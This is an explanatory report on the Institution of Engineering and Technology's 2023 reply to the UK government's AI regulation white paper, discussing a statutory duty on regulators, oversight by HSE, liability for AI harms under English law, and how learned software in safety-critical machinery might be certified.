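# The Institution of Engineering and Technology's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

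## What the white paper proposed and how the IET answered

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a policy document that may lead to new law. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles to artificial intelligence (AI), with no new law at first and no new AI regulator. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK-based professional body for engineers, responded to the government's consultation that June. Its response, *AI regulation* (2023), accepted the general approach but asked for a legal duty on regulators, an oversight body that could punish misuse, official safety guidance, and clearer law on liability and data.

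The IET is a registered charity that had over 155,000 members in 148 countries when it replied to the white paper. It took its present form in March 2006, when the Institution of Electrical Engineers merged with the Institution of Incorporated Engineers, according to the IET's *Our structure* page. Its royal charter dates from 1921, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry gives its purpose as the general advancement of science, engineering and technology. It makes around 30 policy submissions a year to the UK government and the EU.

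Engineers have a direct stake in AI rules. The IET awards titles such as Chartered Engineer under licence from the Engineering Council, accredits over 1,300 undergraduate programmes and publishes the Wiring Regulations for electrical installations. It therefore already helps decide who is competent to build things and how to build them safely. In its reply, the IET named construction, energy, healthcare and manufacturing as fields where AI could raise productivity. All four contain safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people or do serious damage.

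### The white paper's design

The white paper appeared on 29 March 2023 under Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. It followed a policy paper of July 2022, on which over 130 people and organisations had commented. The UK government avoided a strict legal definition of AI and described it by two features, adaptivity and autonomy. AI systems are adaptive in that they work by finding patterns in data, often ones that people cannot easily follow, which makes an outcome hard to explain. They are autonomous in that some of them can make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome.

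The five principles were these:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and safely throughout their life, and the people in charge of them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** The relevant people should know when, how and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
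- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, with clear lines of responsibility.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Ministers gave sector regulators the job of applying these principles. These regulators are public bodies that already enforce rules in one field, such as medicines, aviation or workplace safety. Ministers wanted them to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, a program that spots superficial scratches on machinery may be low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a shop's customer service chatbot needs lighter rules than a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis.

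The white paper also said regulators should weigh the risks of using AI against the benefits lost by not using it, including in safety-critical work. Its introduction gave the control of nuclear fusion as a case where AI had "revolutionised" safety-critical practice on a large scale. The IET disagreed, replying that caution should come first in such an application and that systems must meet accepted levels of safety "regardless of opportunity costs". The government's footnote for the example cites a post by the AI company DeepMind and a research paper on plasma control, both from 2022, which are weak support for a claim about industry at large.

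At first the principles would have no legal force. Donelan argued that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. But some regulators had told the UK government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles, and others doubted that a voluntary scheme would work. So ministers said they expected to add a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows". This duty, set by Act of Parliament, would require regulators to have due regard to the five principles. It would be a fairly light obligation, because a regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers also kept the option of dropping the duty if monitoring suggested that regulators were managing without it.

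Central government kept a set of coordinating jobs for itself, which the white paper calls central functions. The UK government listed seven:

- monitoring and evaluating the framework
- helping regulators apply the principles consistently
- assessing risks across the whole economy
- supporting innovators, including through "sandboxes", schemes in which regulators help firms bring new products to market
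- educating businesses and the public
- scanning for new developments
- keeping UK rules compatible with those abroad

The white paper ruled out a new cross-sector AI regulator on the grounds that one would cause "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. It left open whether an independent body might eventually take over the central functions.

Ministers thought it too soon to change who is legally liable when AI does harm, or to regulate foundation models specifically. Foundation models are trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks; the best known are the large language models behind chatbots. Because a foundation model can be used in almost any industry, it is unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, which is awkward for a scheme built on sector regulators. Ministers put access to data outside the scope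 of the framework.

### The consultation

The government asked 33 questions. Twenty-two had plain numbers, and the rest were in lettered groups: four on legal responsibility (L), three on foundation models (F) and four on sandboxes (S). Twelve were multiple choice and 21 allowed free-text answers. According to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023) consultation page, anyone with an interest could reply.

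The consultation ran for 12 weeks and closed on 21 June 2023. Officials received 409 written responses, 232 through an online survey and 177 by email. After they removed 50 duplicate, blank or spam responses, 359 remained, 209 from the survey and 150 from email. They also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and other meetings. These figures come from the UK government's formal reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published on 6 February 2024. The government had promised to reply within six months of publishing the white paper, but took more than ten.

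Question 1 of the consultation had two wordings. In the body of the white paper, ministers asked whether making organisations declare their use of AI would "improve transparency". In the list of questions at the back, they asked whether it would "adequately ensure transparency", which is a much stronger claim. The UK government corrected the list on 4 July 2023, two weeks after the consultation closed. In the 2024 reply, officials printed the corrected question but reported that a majority thought the measure would "adequately ensure" transparency, so it is hard to know which claim the majority agreed with. The IET answered the weaker version. It wrote that a declaration would improve transparency, but warned that a notice on every product could be as widely ignored as website cookie banners.

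The IET dates its response to 20 June 2023, the day before the deadline. The government's published list of respondents does not include the IET, but officials listed only people and organisations that had used the online survey and agreed to publication. The list has 207 names for 209 survey responses (two gave no name) and leaves out all 150 emailed responses. The IET therefore very probably did not use the survey. It most likely emailed its response, though the government's papers do not confirm this. Its absence from the list does not show that it missed the deadline or that officials overlooked its response.

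It is also unclear whether the government's statistics include the IET's views. Officials counted 66 emailed responses in the statistics because these followed the survey's questions, and read another 84 only for their content. The IET's document falls between the two types, since it cites the question numbers but answers the questions in groups.

### What the IET sent

The response drew on four of the IET's policy panels: digital, healthcare, innovation and skills, and safety. It opened with four main recommendations.

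1. Parliament should place a statutory duty on regulators to implement the framework, so that they take the principles seriously.
2. The government should set up an oversight body to coordinate guidance on good practice and impose sanctions for misuse.
3. The government should fund short, flexible courses in AI skills, because the technology moves so quickly.
4. The government should create a central repository of AI resources, tools and guidelines for businesses.

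The rest of the document follows the order of the white paper, with the question numbers in its headings.

| Heading in the response | Questions | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and redress | 1–6 | People should know when AI is in use, but notices should suit the context |
| Statutory duty | 7–8 | A duty is necessary, with no equivalent alternative |
| Central functions | 9–11 | Support for all of them, with a request to say who will run them and how they will be costed |
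| Encouraging innovation | 12–14 | Courses and a repository for businesses; an awareness campaign and a helpline for consumers |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 15–17 | Outside experts should help design the metrics, and compliance alone is a poor measure |
| Role of regulators | 19, L1 | An oversight body and official safety guidance |
| Role of government and legislation | L2–L3 | Clearer law on liability and data; a review of AI-generated content in virtual reality |
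| Foundation models | F1–F3 | Opposition to using compute (the amount of computation that goes into a model) as a governance tool; more openness about models and their training data |

The IET's response has no headings for questions 18, 20, 21 and 22 or for the four questions on sandboxes. Of these, the IET did not comment on question 20, about a pooled team of AI experts for regulators, or on sandboxes. The closest it came to discussing sandboxes was to praise a robotics centre at Salford University where small firms can test and validate their designs.

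The IET answered other questions under unexpected headings. Question 21 was about which tools outside regulation, such as technical standards and assurance techniques (ways of checking that a system deserves trust), would help organisations most. The IET responded under the role of regulators, where it asked for guidance from the British Standards Institution (BSI) or the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator of workplace health and safety. Question 14, on how to avoid contradictory guidance, falls within the range for "Encouraging innovation", but the IET also discussed it under the role of regulators. In the same passage, it expressed scepticism that regulators are best placed to apply the principles, which in effect answers question 18.

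The response also covers slightly less than its headings suggest. "Transparency and redress" covers two questions about how people can challenge AI decisions or get compensation, but the IET addressed neither there. The relevant remark, that victims of AI-related damage have fewer obvious paths to legal action, comes four headings later, under legislation. The IET did not say directly whether the five principles cover the risks of AI, which was question 5 and arguably the most basic one the government asked.

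### What the IET had already said in 2022

Much of the response was not new. On 24 November 2022 the institution had submitted the IET's *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022) to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee's inquiry, as the UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) record shows, had opened a month earlier and would run until May 2024. Four passages went from that evidence into the 2023 response almost word for word:

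- **The oversight body.** Both texts suggest housing it within HSE, and both praise HSE's record of "excellence, impartiality, credibility and accountability".
- **Official safety guidance.** Both ask the government to fund it through a trusted institution such as BSI or HSE, with the IET's own safety principles as a starting point.
- **Liability.** Both point out that when an AI system causes damage, the person overseeing it may not have been negligent, so the victim may have nobody obvious to sue.
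- **Data law.** Both complain that organisations do not know which openly accessible data they may legally use to develop AI.

In 2022, the IET had also described transparency as both making a system's workings understandable and telling people where, when and how it is in use.

Reusing text is normal for a body that writes so many submissions, and here it shows that the IET already wanted an oversight body with sanctions four months before the white paper appeared. But by relying on old passages, the IET did not directly answer the reasons ministers had since given for avoiding a new AI regulator and leaving liability unchanged. It did add two new arguments for the oversight body, about contradictory guidance and about industries with no obvious regulator.

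Most of the new material responds to topics the white paper raised: the statutory duty, the central functions, the metrics for judging the framework and the governance of foundation models. The funded short courses and the repository, also new, respond to a question about what would help businesses to use AI with confidence. The passage on virtual reality, which warns about AI-generated child abuse material, matches no question in the consultation. The IET dropped some of the older text, including lessons from the United Arab Emirates and the United States and a suggestion that people refused a service by an AI system should learn the smallest change that would have led to approval.

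The IET also changed the order of its priorities. In 2022 its summary opened with a call for legislation on responsibility, sanctions and data, and its headline requests included official safety guidance. By June 2023 the IET had dropped both from its four main recommendations and added courses and the repository, though it still argued for the legislation and guidance in the body of the text, partly in bold type. It gave no reason for the change, but may have wanted to suit a consultation with "pro-innovation" in its title.

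## Making sector regulators act, and act consistently

In 2023, regulators could legally ignore the white paper's five principles. The IET thought only a statutory duty could change that.

### A legal duty on regulators

Ministers proposed a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The IET asked for a duty "to implement the framework", which sounds much stronger, but the IET did not comment on the difference.

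English courts have worked out what "due regard" means mostly in equality cases. In *Baker* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a public body under such a duty must give the goal whatever weight is appropriate in the circumstances, but does not have to achieve a particular result. A court can quash a decision if the body failed to do this, but the body may then reach the same decision again. This happened with the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people pay for care. In 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed the government's decision to close the fund because the minister had not given due regard to equality. The government again decided to close the fund in 2014, and did so in 2015.

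A due-regard duty for AI would probably work in the same way. Suppose HSE revised its guidance on machinery without considering whether anyone could explain an AI controller's decisions. A trade union could ask a court to review the guidance, and the court could make HSE reconsider. HSE could then consider the point properly and leave the guidance unchanged. The duty also wouldn't give regulators new powers, so a regulator with no right to inspect an algorithm wouldn't gain one.

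The IET also wanted exemptions, subject to monitoring and evaluation, to avoid duplicated effort in areas that already use AI carefully. Exemptions make sense if regulators have a duty to implement the framework, but they would add little under a duty of due regard, since a regulator with good rules could record that it has them and do nothing more. The IET did not say who would grant exemptions or on what evidence, and a loose system could exempt the regulators that the duty was meant to make act.

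In its February 2024 reply, the UK government reported that most respondents supported the duty. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and around a third wanted further legal measures, often wider powers for regulators. Ministers still anticipated introducing the duty after a period without one, but said they would "not rush to legislate" and would evaluate whether it was necessary. They would base that evaluation partly on the AI strategy updates they had asked regulators to publish by 30 April 2024. These updates are a fairly weak test, because a regulator can describe good plans without carrying them out.

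Ministers have since relied on letters. *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), from the science and technology department (DSIT) and the business department (DBT), shows that they wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026, including HSE and the medicines regulator. In the template letter, the two secretaries of state, Kendall and Kyle (2026), opened by calling economic growth a top priority. Many regulators, HSE among them, already have a statutory duty to have regard to growth. The AI principles have no such backing, so when a regulator has to trade safety or explainability against growth, only growth has a legal duty behind it. This imbalance seems to me the best argument for the IET's duty, even in its weaker form.

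The imbalance matters less for safety, which HSE and similar bodies must protect anyway, than for principles such as explainability and contestability.

### Contradictory guidance and gaps

A duty on each regulator would not make them agree with one another. The IET objected to leaving AI regulation to existing regulators because it thought they were likely to produce contradictory guidance and that some industries might have no obvious regulator.

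Guidance from different regulators could conflict over a hospital robot that lifts patients. The robot might count as a medical device, as work equipment and, if it has a camera, as a system that processes personal data. A safety investigator would want months of video after an accident, but a data protection regulator would want the hospital to delete footage it no longer needs. Both positions are reasonable, but the hospital needs a single answer on how long to keep the video.

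The IET's oversight body would both coordinate guidance and punish misuse, which are different jobs. A committee with a small staff can compare draft guidance and point out conflicts. A body that fines companies needs legal powers, investigators, an appeals process and a definition of misuse, which the IET did not supply. The white paper's principles could not serve as the definition, because they set out what regulators should consider and did not bind companies. Elsewhere in its response, the IET asked for legislation on powers to sanction misuse, and its oversight body would have depended on it.

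Few respondents seem to have shared the IET's doubts about existing regulators. The UK government reported that nearly all agreed regulators were best placed to lead, though some worried about the lack of a specific oversight body and some wanted a new AI regulator. But nearly half of those who answered the questions on legal responsibility shared the IET's concern about poor coordination or inconsistency, and regulators said that some emerging AI risks did not fall clearly within anyone's remit.

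Ministers put a unit inside DSIT in charge of coordination and planned a steering committee of officials and regulators for spring 2024. They also announced £10 million to build regulators' technical skills, instead of the pooled team of experts they had proposed in 2023. Split evenly among the 19 regulators that received the 2026 letter, the money would come to about £530,000 each. A separate pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, brought together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial services. It could help a firm with a question that crossed those four remits, but it included no safety regulator, so it would not have settled the hospital's problem.

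Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT, the unit's home, in the summer of 2026 (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). That September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law as "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. This finding supports the IET's worry about coordination, though not necessarily its solution.

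### Could HSE do the job?

The IET suggests placing the oversight body within HSE, which has several advantages. HSE works across many industries, its inspectors can stop dangerous work on the spot, and it can prosecute. Most of the law it enforces sets goals without prescribing methods, so that law applies to AI-controlled machines without amendment.

But HSE's remit is much narrower than the white paper's. On its AI page, HSE limits its role to workplaces where it is the enforcing authority, the design and supply of machinery and other products for use at work, and AI that affects its role of protecting people and places. Other regulators cover aviation safety (the Civil Aviation Authority), medical devices (the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency) and nuclear sites (the Office for Nuclear Regulation). Parliament made nuclear regulation independent of HSE in 2014, and putting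 HSE in charge of AI across all these fields would partly reverse that. HSE also has no particular expertise in biased lending decisions or chatbots that give bad legal advice.

A smaller version of the idea looks more workable. HSE could coordinate guidance on physical safety, while another body dealt with discrimination, privacy and consumer harm. Something like this already exists in a weak form, since HSE belongs to a network of UK health and safety regulators that has a subgroup on AI and innovation. The subgroup is a forum for encouraging consistency and cannot impose sanctions.

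HSE does not appear to want a special role. It revised its policy statement in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The statement does not mention the white paper or its five principles. HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel" and employers manage it like any other risk. For now, employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In board minutes from the same month, HSE (2026) recorded that the law makes those who run workplaces responsible for identifying AI risks, while inspectors judge how well they do it.

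That approach suits a regulator whose law already covers the harm, but it is less helpful to an employer who wants to know what an adequate risk assessment for a learning system looks like. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, about three years after the IET asked for official guidance.

### Central functions and how to judge them

As possible hosts for the central functions, the IET suggested the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Information Commissioner's Office and Innovate UK, a funding agency. It also proposed some additions:

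- financial support for AI innovation, particularly in small and medium-sized firms
- an ethics board with members from a range of backgrounds, to check that the framework met ethical standards
- a platform where businesses, researchers and regulators could share research, case studies and good practice

The IET also proposed a central repository for businesses, which was one of its four main recommendations. It did not explain how the repository would differ from the sharing platform, and one website could probably do both jobs. It also did not explain how the ethics board would relate to the oversight body, or whether the board could make a regulator change guidance it found unethical. The IET was worried about contradictory guidance, yet it proposed two more sources of guidance and did not estimate what either would cost.

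Ministers said the government would deliver the central functions itself at first, working with regulators and others. They did not mention an ethics board in that part of their reply. They promised that the AI and Digital Hub would publish anonymised case studies, which was the closest they came to the repository.

The IET argued that compliance alone is not enough to measure success, because it "just shows that processes are being followed". The point is sound, since a factory can complete every risk assessment on time and still run a robot that hits people. The IET preferred evidence of innovation and risk management, using metrics designed with academics, professional bodies, user industries and technology firms.

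Its alternatives have problems too. AI investment might rise because models got cheaper, whatever regulators did. Risk management is easier to observe, but an auditor who counts risk registers is again measuring compliance. Injuries and near misses would be a better test, provided that accident reports recorded whether AI was involved. HSE intends to consult in 2026/27 on changes to the rules for reporting workplace accidents, which would be a good time to add a question about AI, though it has not said that it will. More basically, regulators need to know where AI is in use. HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) set out to document this, partly through an anonymous survey, in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*.

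The government reported that most respondents liked its general approach to monitoring, but many wanted detail on data and measures of success. It promised a targeted consultation on metrics in spring 2024. Only half of respondents thought the framework struck the right balance between innovation, known risks and future-proofing.

### Who pays when nobody was careless?

The IET wanted new legislation on who is responsible for harm from AI, because the person overseeing the system may not have been negligent. Negligence is the usual, but not the only, basis for suing over an accident.

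In one hypothetical case, a warehouse robot uses a camera and an AI model to slow down near people. It fails to recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet and breaks her arm. The supervisor was watching properly and had no warning. The worker has several possible claims under English law.

If she sues the supervisor for negligence, her claim fails. She could sue the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the model, but she would have to show that a reasonably careful developer would have tested for crouching people. The evidence is in the developer's files, and she would need an expert to interpret it.

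Her employer owes her a personal duty to take reasonable care over equipment and working methods, and cannot escape it by blaming a contractor. If the warehouse never assessed the risk of the robot failing to detect someone, she has a good claim. Under the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, her employer is also treated as negligent if a defect in its equipment is a third party's fault, even when nobody can identify the third party. But somebody must have been at fault, so this route may fail if every company involved took reasonable care.

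Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injuries that a defective product causes, whether or not it was careless. The Act covers workers as well as consumers. A warehouse worker injured by a robot must prove that the robot was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. The producer has a defence if nobody could have been expected to discover the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which might matter a lot for an AI model that fails unpredictably. Her claim is simpler if the model came inside the robot than if the warehouse downloaded it separately, because the Act was written for physical goods.

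The IET was right that a claim against a careful supervisor would fail, but it concluded too much from this about the victim's overall position. An injured employee can sue their employer, who must by law carry insurance. A visitor to the warehouse would find it harder to get compensation, since the 1969 Act protects only employees. Someone who lost money through faulty AI advice would be worse off still, as the 1987 Act does not cover purely financial loss.

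In its 2024 reply, the UK government reported that most respondents doubted existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively, though they did not agree on who should bear it. Ministers said there was "no easy answer" and focused first on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This focus does little for a worker hurt by a specialised warehouse robot.

Lawyers have since challenged the IET's premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). It concluded that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The final version has more on duties that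 an organisation cannot delegate (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). The warehouse worker would rely on these duties. But the taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

The statement does not bind courts, and it addresses a slightly different question from the IET's. A judge may be able to find the right answer after a long trial, but the worker first needs to know whether she can afford to start one.

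The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has been more critical of the present rules. In the terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025), it called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. It opened a consultation in October 2026. The proposals on its *Product liability* page would define AI systems and software as products however a supplier delivers them. They would also let a court presume a defect when a claimant faces exceptional difficulty with evidence, and the producer would then have to disprove it. Both changes would help the warehouse worker, especially the second. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the commission expects to report late that year, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028.

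Parliament has already gone further for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives, with regulatory penalties if it falls short, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the vehicle's driving. The two Acts provide much of what the IET wanted: a named responsible party, sanctions, and compensation that does not depend on finding a careless human. They cover only vehicles, though, and the warehouse's insurer pays only if the employer is legally liable.

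### UK legislation in December 2026

Parliament has not enacted the statutory duty or created an oversight body of the kind the IET proposed. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

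Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in September 2026. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). That goes beyond the IET's plan, which left sector regulators in charge of their own fields. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The warehouse could be left with that liability if its contract with the robot's supplier limited what it could recover.

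In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. It recommended a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. In 2023 the IET and ministers were discussing a duty on regulators to consider principles. A duty on developers would apply to the companies that build the systems, even in an industry with no obvious regulator.

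Ministers have moved slightly towards legal powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

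Otherwise, the government's position is close to that of 2023. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, it stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. There is no timetable for a British AI bill.

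## Showing that AI in a safety-critical system is safe

Even with a statutory duty or a new regulator, someone would still have to show that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. The IET's bluntest objection to the white paper was about safety in nuclear fusion.

### The fusion example

The UK government's claim about fusion in paragraph 19 of the white paper was based on an experiment. DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a controller in a simulator, then used it to adjust the magnets that hold hot plasma in place inside a research machine in Lausanne. No fusion plant was selling electricity in 2023, so there was not yet an industrial practice for AI to revolutionise.

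The IET could have pointed this out, but it relied instead on the general rule that accepted levels of safety apply no matter what benefits are lost by not using AI.

British safety regulation partly works this way already. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for almost any large group of workers. A machine's profits can't justify a risk above that limit. Below it, employers must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The IET's rule makes sense if it applies to the limit.

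The rule works less well when the lost benefit is safety. An AI inspection system might miss some cracks in a pressure vessel and still find more than tired human inspectors do. Rejecting it because it falls short of an accepted level would leave more cracks undetected. The IET was less strict in its guide for engineers, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It said that an occasional wrong decision may be acceptable when AI detects serious threats that nobody could detect before, though perhaps not where a mistake would be catastrophic.

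### Standards and codes of practice

The official safety guidance that the IET wanted could have been a British Standard or an HSE Approved Code of Practice. The IET described both as "not legally binding". That is fair for a standard, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but it understates the legal force of an Approved Code of Practice.

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if HSE prosecutes someone for breaking the underlying law and shows that they did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach of the law as proved on that point, unless it is satisfied that they complied with the law in some other way.

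For example, the law requires employers to keep workers away from dangerous parts of machinery. Suppose an approved code said that a camera with an AI model must never be the only means of doing this. If an employer relied on the camera alone and a worker lost a finger, the employer would have to convince the court that the arrangement was adequate anyway. Without the code, HSE would have to prove that the arrangement was inadequate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. The presumption applies only in criminal cases, so it would not directly help the worker to sue.

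HSE can also approve all or part of a code that someone else wrote, if it consults other government bodies and the Secretary of State consents. It could in principle approve a British Standard or a chapter of the IET's guide this way. The guidance HSE plans for 2026/27 will be an approved code only if HSE issues it as one.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on electronic or programmable controls working correctly. For example, a light curtain around a press protects workers only if a sensor detects a broken beam and a controller cuts the power. A steel guard around the same press is not an example of functional safety, because it protects workers without any electronics.

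The basic international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Car makers, railways and the process industries have their own versions. Engineers begin with the hazards and work out which safety functions would control them, such as stopping a blade when something interrupts a light beam. They then give each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, according to how much it has to reduce the risk.

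Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail. A software bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and nobody can measure in advance how many bugs remain. IEC 61508 therefore regulates how software is written, requiring developers to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and to use stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. The results go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

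Machine learning complicates the first step of this process because there is often no complete specification. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the consultancy Adelard pointed out that engineers who could specify the right output for every input could probably program the system conventionally. Even simple rules have gaps. The IET's example is "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which is wrong when the light is broken or a police officer waves the driver through. Human drivers can use common sense in these cases, but a model has only its training data to rely on.

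In practice the training data becomes the specification, and it may specify the wrong thing. Adelard describes a model for reading X-rays that could learn to recognise the hospital's name on the image, because most of the positive examples came from one place. The model would do well in tests on similar images and fail elsewhere.

To repair such a fault, engineers have to change the data or the model and retrain it, rather than edit a line of code. Retraining may alter the model's behaviour on every input, including those it handled correctly before. Even the order of the training examples can make a significant difference. Testing is also less informative than it is for conventional software, where testers concentrate on boundary values, such as the highest permitted temperature, because behaviour between the boundaries is predictable. A learned model can fail far from any boundary that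 a tester would think to check.

A model can get worse over time even if nobody changes it. The IET calls this drift and lists causes such as changing seasons and ageing sensors. An attacker could also feed a system misleading data. The remedy is to monitor the incoming data, retrain and retest the model when needed, and update the assurance case before the system goes back into service.

### The ten pillars

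The IET first set out ten "pillars" of AI safety in a short 2022 paper, *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, and in 2023 offered them to the government as a starting point for official guidance. The 2024 guide expands them to about 50 pages. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, funded the guide, though the ministry does not endorse its contents. The working group included former HSE and nuclear inspectors and staff from firms such as Thales, Dyson and Arup.

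| Pillar in 2024 | Place and name in 2022 | Main advice in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis and risk assessment | 8. Dynamic hazards and safety arguments | Work out how an AI error could lead to harm, with a data scientist's help |
| 2. Specification and architecture | 10. Specification | Start from the hazards, not from whatever data is to hand |
| 3. Data | 1. Data | Keep training and test data independent; look for bias, gaps and drift |
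| 4. Machine learning | 3. Learning | Justify the learning method and its statistical assumptions |
| 5. Verification, validation and assurance | 4. Verification and validation | Back up tests with analysis |
| 6. Security | 5. Security | Protect the data, model and supply chain from design to disposal |
| 7. Algorithmic behaviour | 6. Algorithmic behaviours | Understand why outputs occur; make safety limits impossible to breach |
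| 8. Human factors | 7. Human factors | Give supervisors enough information and time to step in |
| 9. Maintenance and operation | 9. Maintenance and operation | Reassess safety after every change |
| 10. Legal and ethical considerations | 2. Legal and ethical considerations | Settle who is accountable at each stage |

The pillars cover almost the same topics as before, but they now roughly follow the stages of IEC 61508, from hazard analysis to operation. Law and ethics have moved from second place to last.

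Between 2022 and 2024 the IET moved closer, on the whole, to conventional safety engineering. In 2022 it called traditional methods of hazard analysis "problematic" for AI and recommended techniques that study the behaviour of the whole system. By 2024 it was presenting the traditional methods as the common choice and the others as a possible addition. It had also suggested in 2022 that unplanned behaviour might be desirable if it helped a system to adapt. The guide was stricter, stating that a system that keeps learning while in use is inconsistent with existing safety standards because every change needs a fresh assessment. The IET also gave much more space to architecture, meaning how to arrange the other components so that an AI error does no harm.

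The guide contains two mistakes that could mislead a newcomer. The IET blames overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training examples, on too much data, when the usual cause is too few examples for the size of the model. The IET also says that engineers can use a model's test performance to fine-tune it, but then the test data would no longer be independent, as the previous chapter says it should be.

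### An illustration: a camera that stops a machine

Suppose a factory wants a camera and an AI model to stop a cutting machine whenever a person comes near. (This example does not come from the IET.) The target is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, where a dangerous failure is the machine continuing to run when someone comes near.

If failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the factory must test until a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures. That happens when *rT* is about 3, so *T* is about 3/*r*. To show that the rate is below one failure per million hours, the factory needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years on one machine.

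The target in this example matches the limit for level 2 of IEC 61508, for safety functions in frequent or continuous use. The same sum gives these figures for the other levels:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
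| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A company with 1,000 identical machines could collect 3 million hours in about four months. But a single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and might hurt somebody. The IET also concluded, without doing this calculation, that testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the failure rates that the standards require.

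The calculation also assumes, generously, that the failure rate stays constant, that one failure does not make another more likely, that the software does not change, and that somebody notices every failure. The test must also resemble real use. An hour in which nobody approaches the machine is weak evidence of safety, because it does not test whether the camera detects people.

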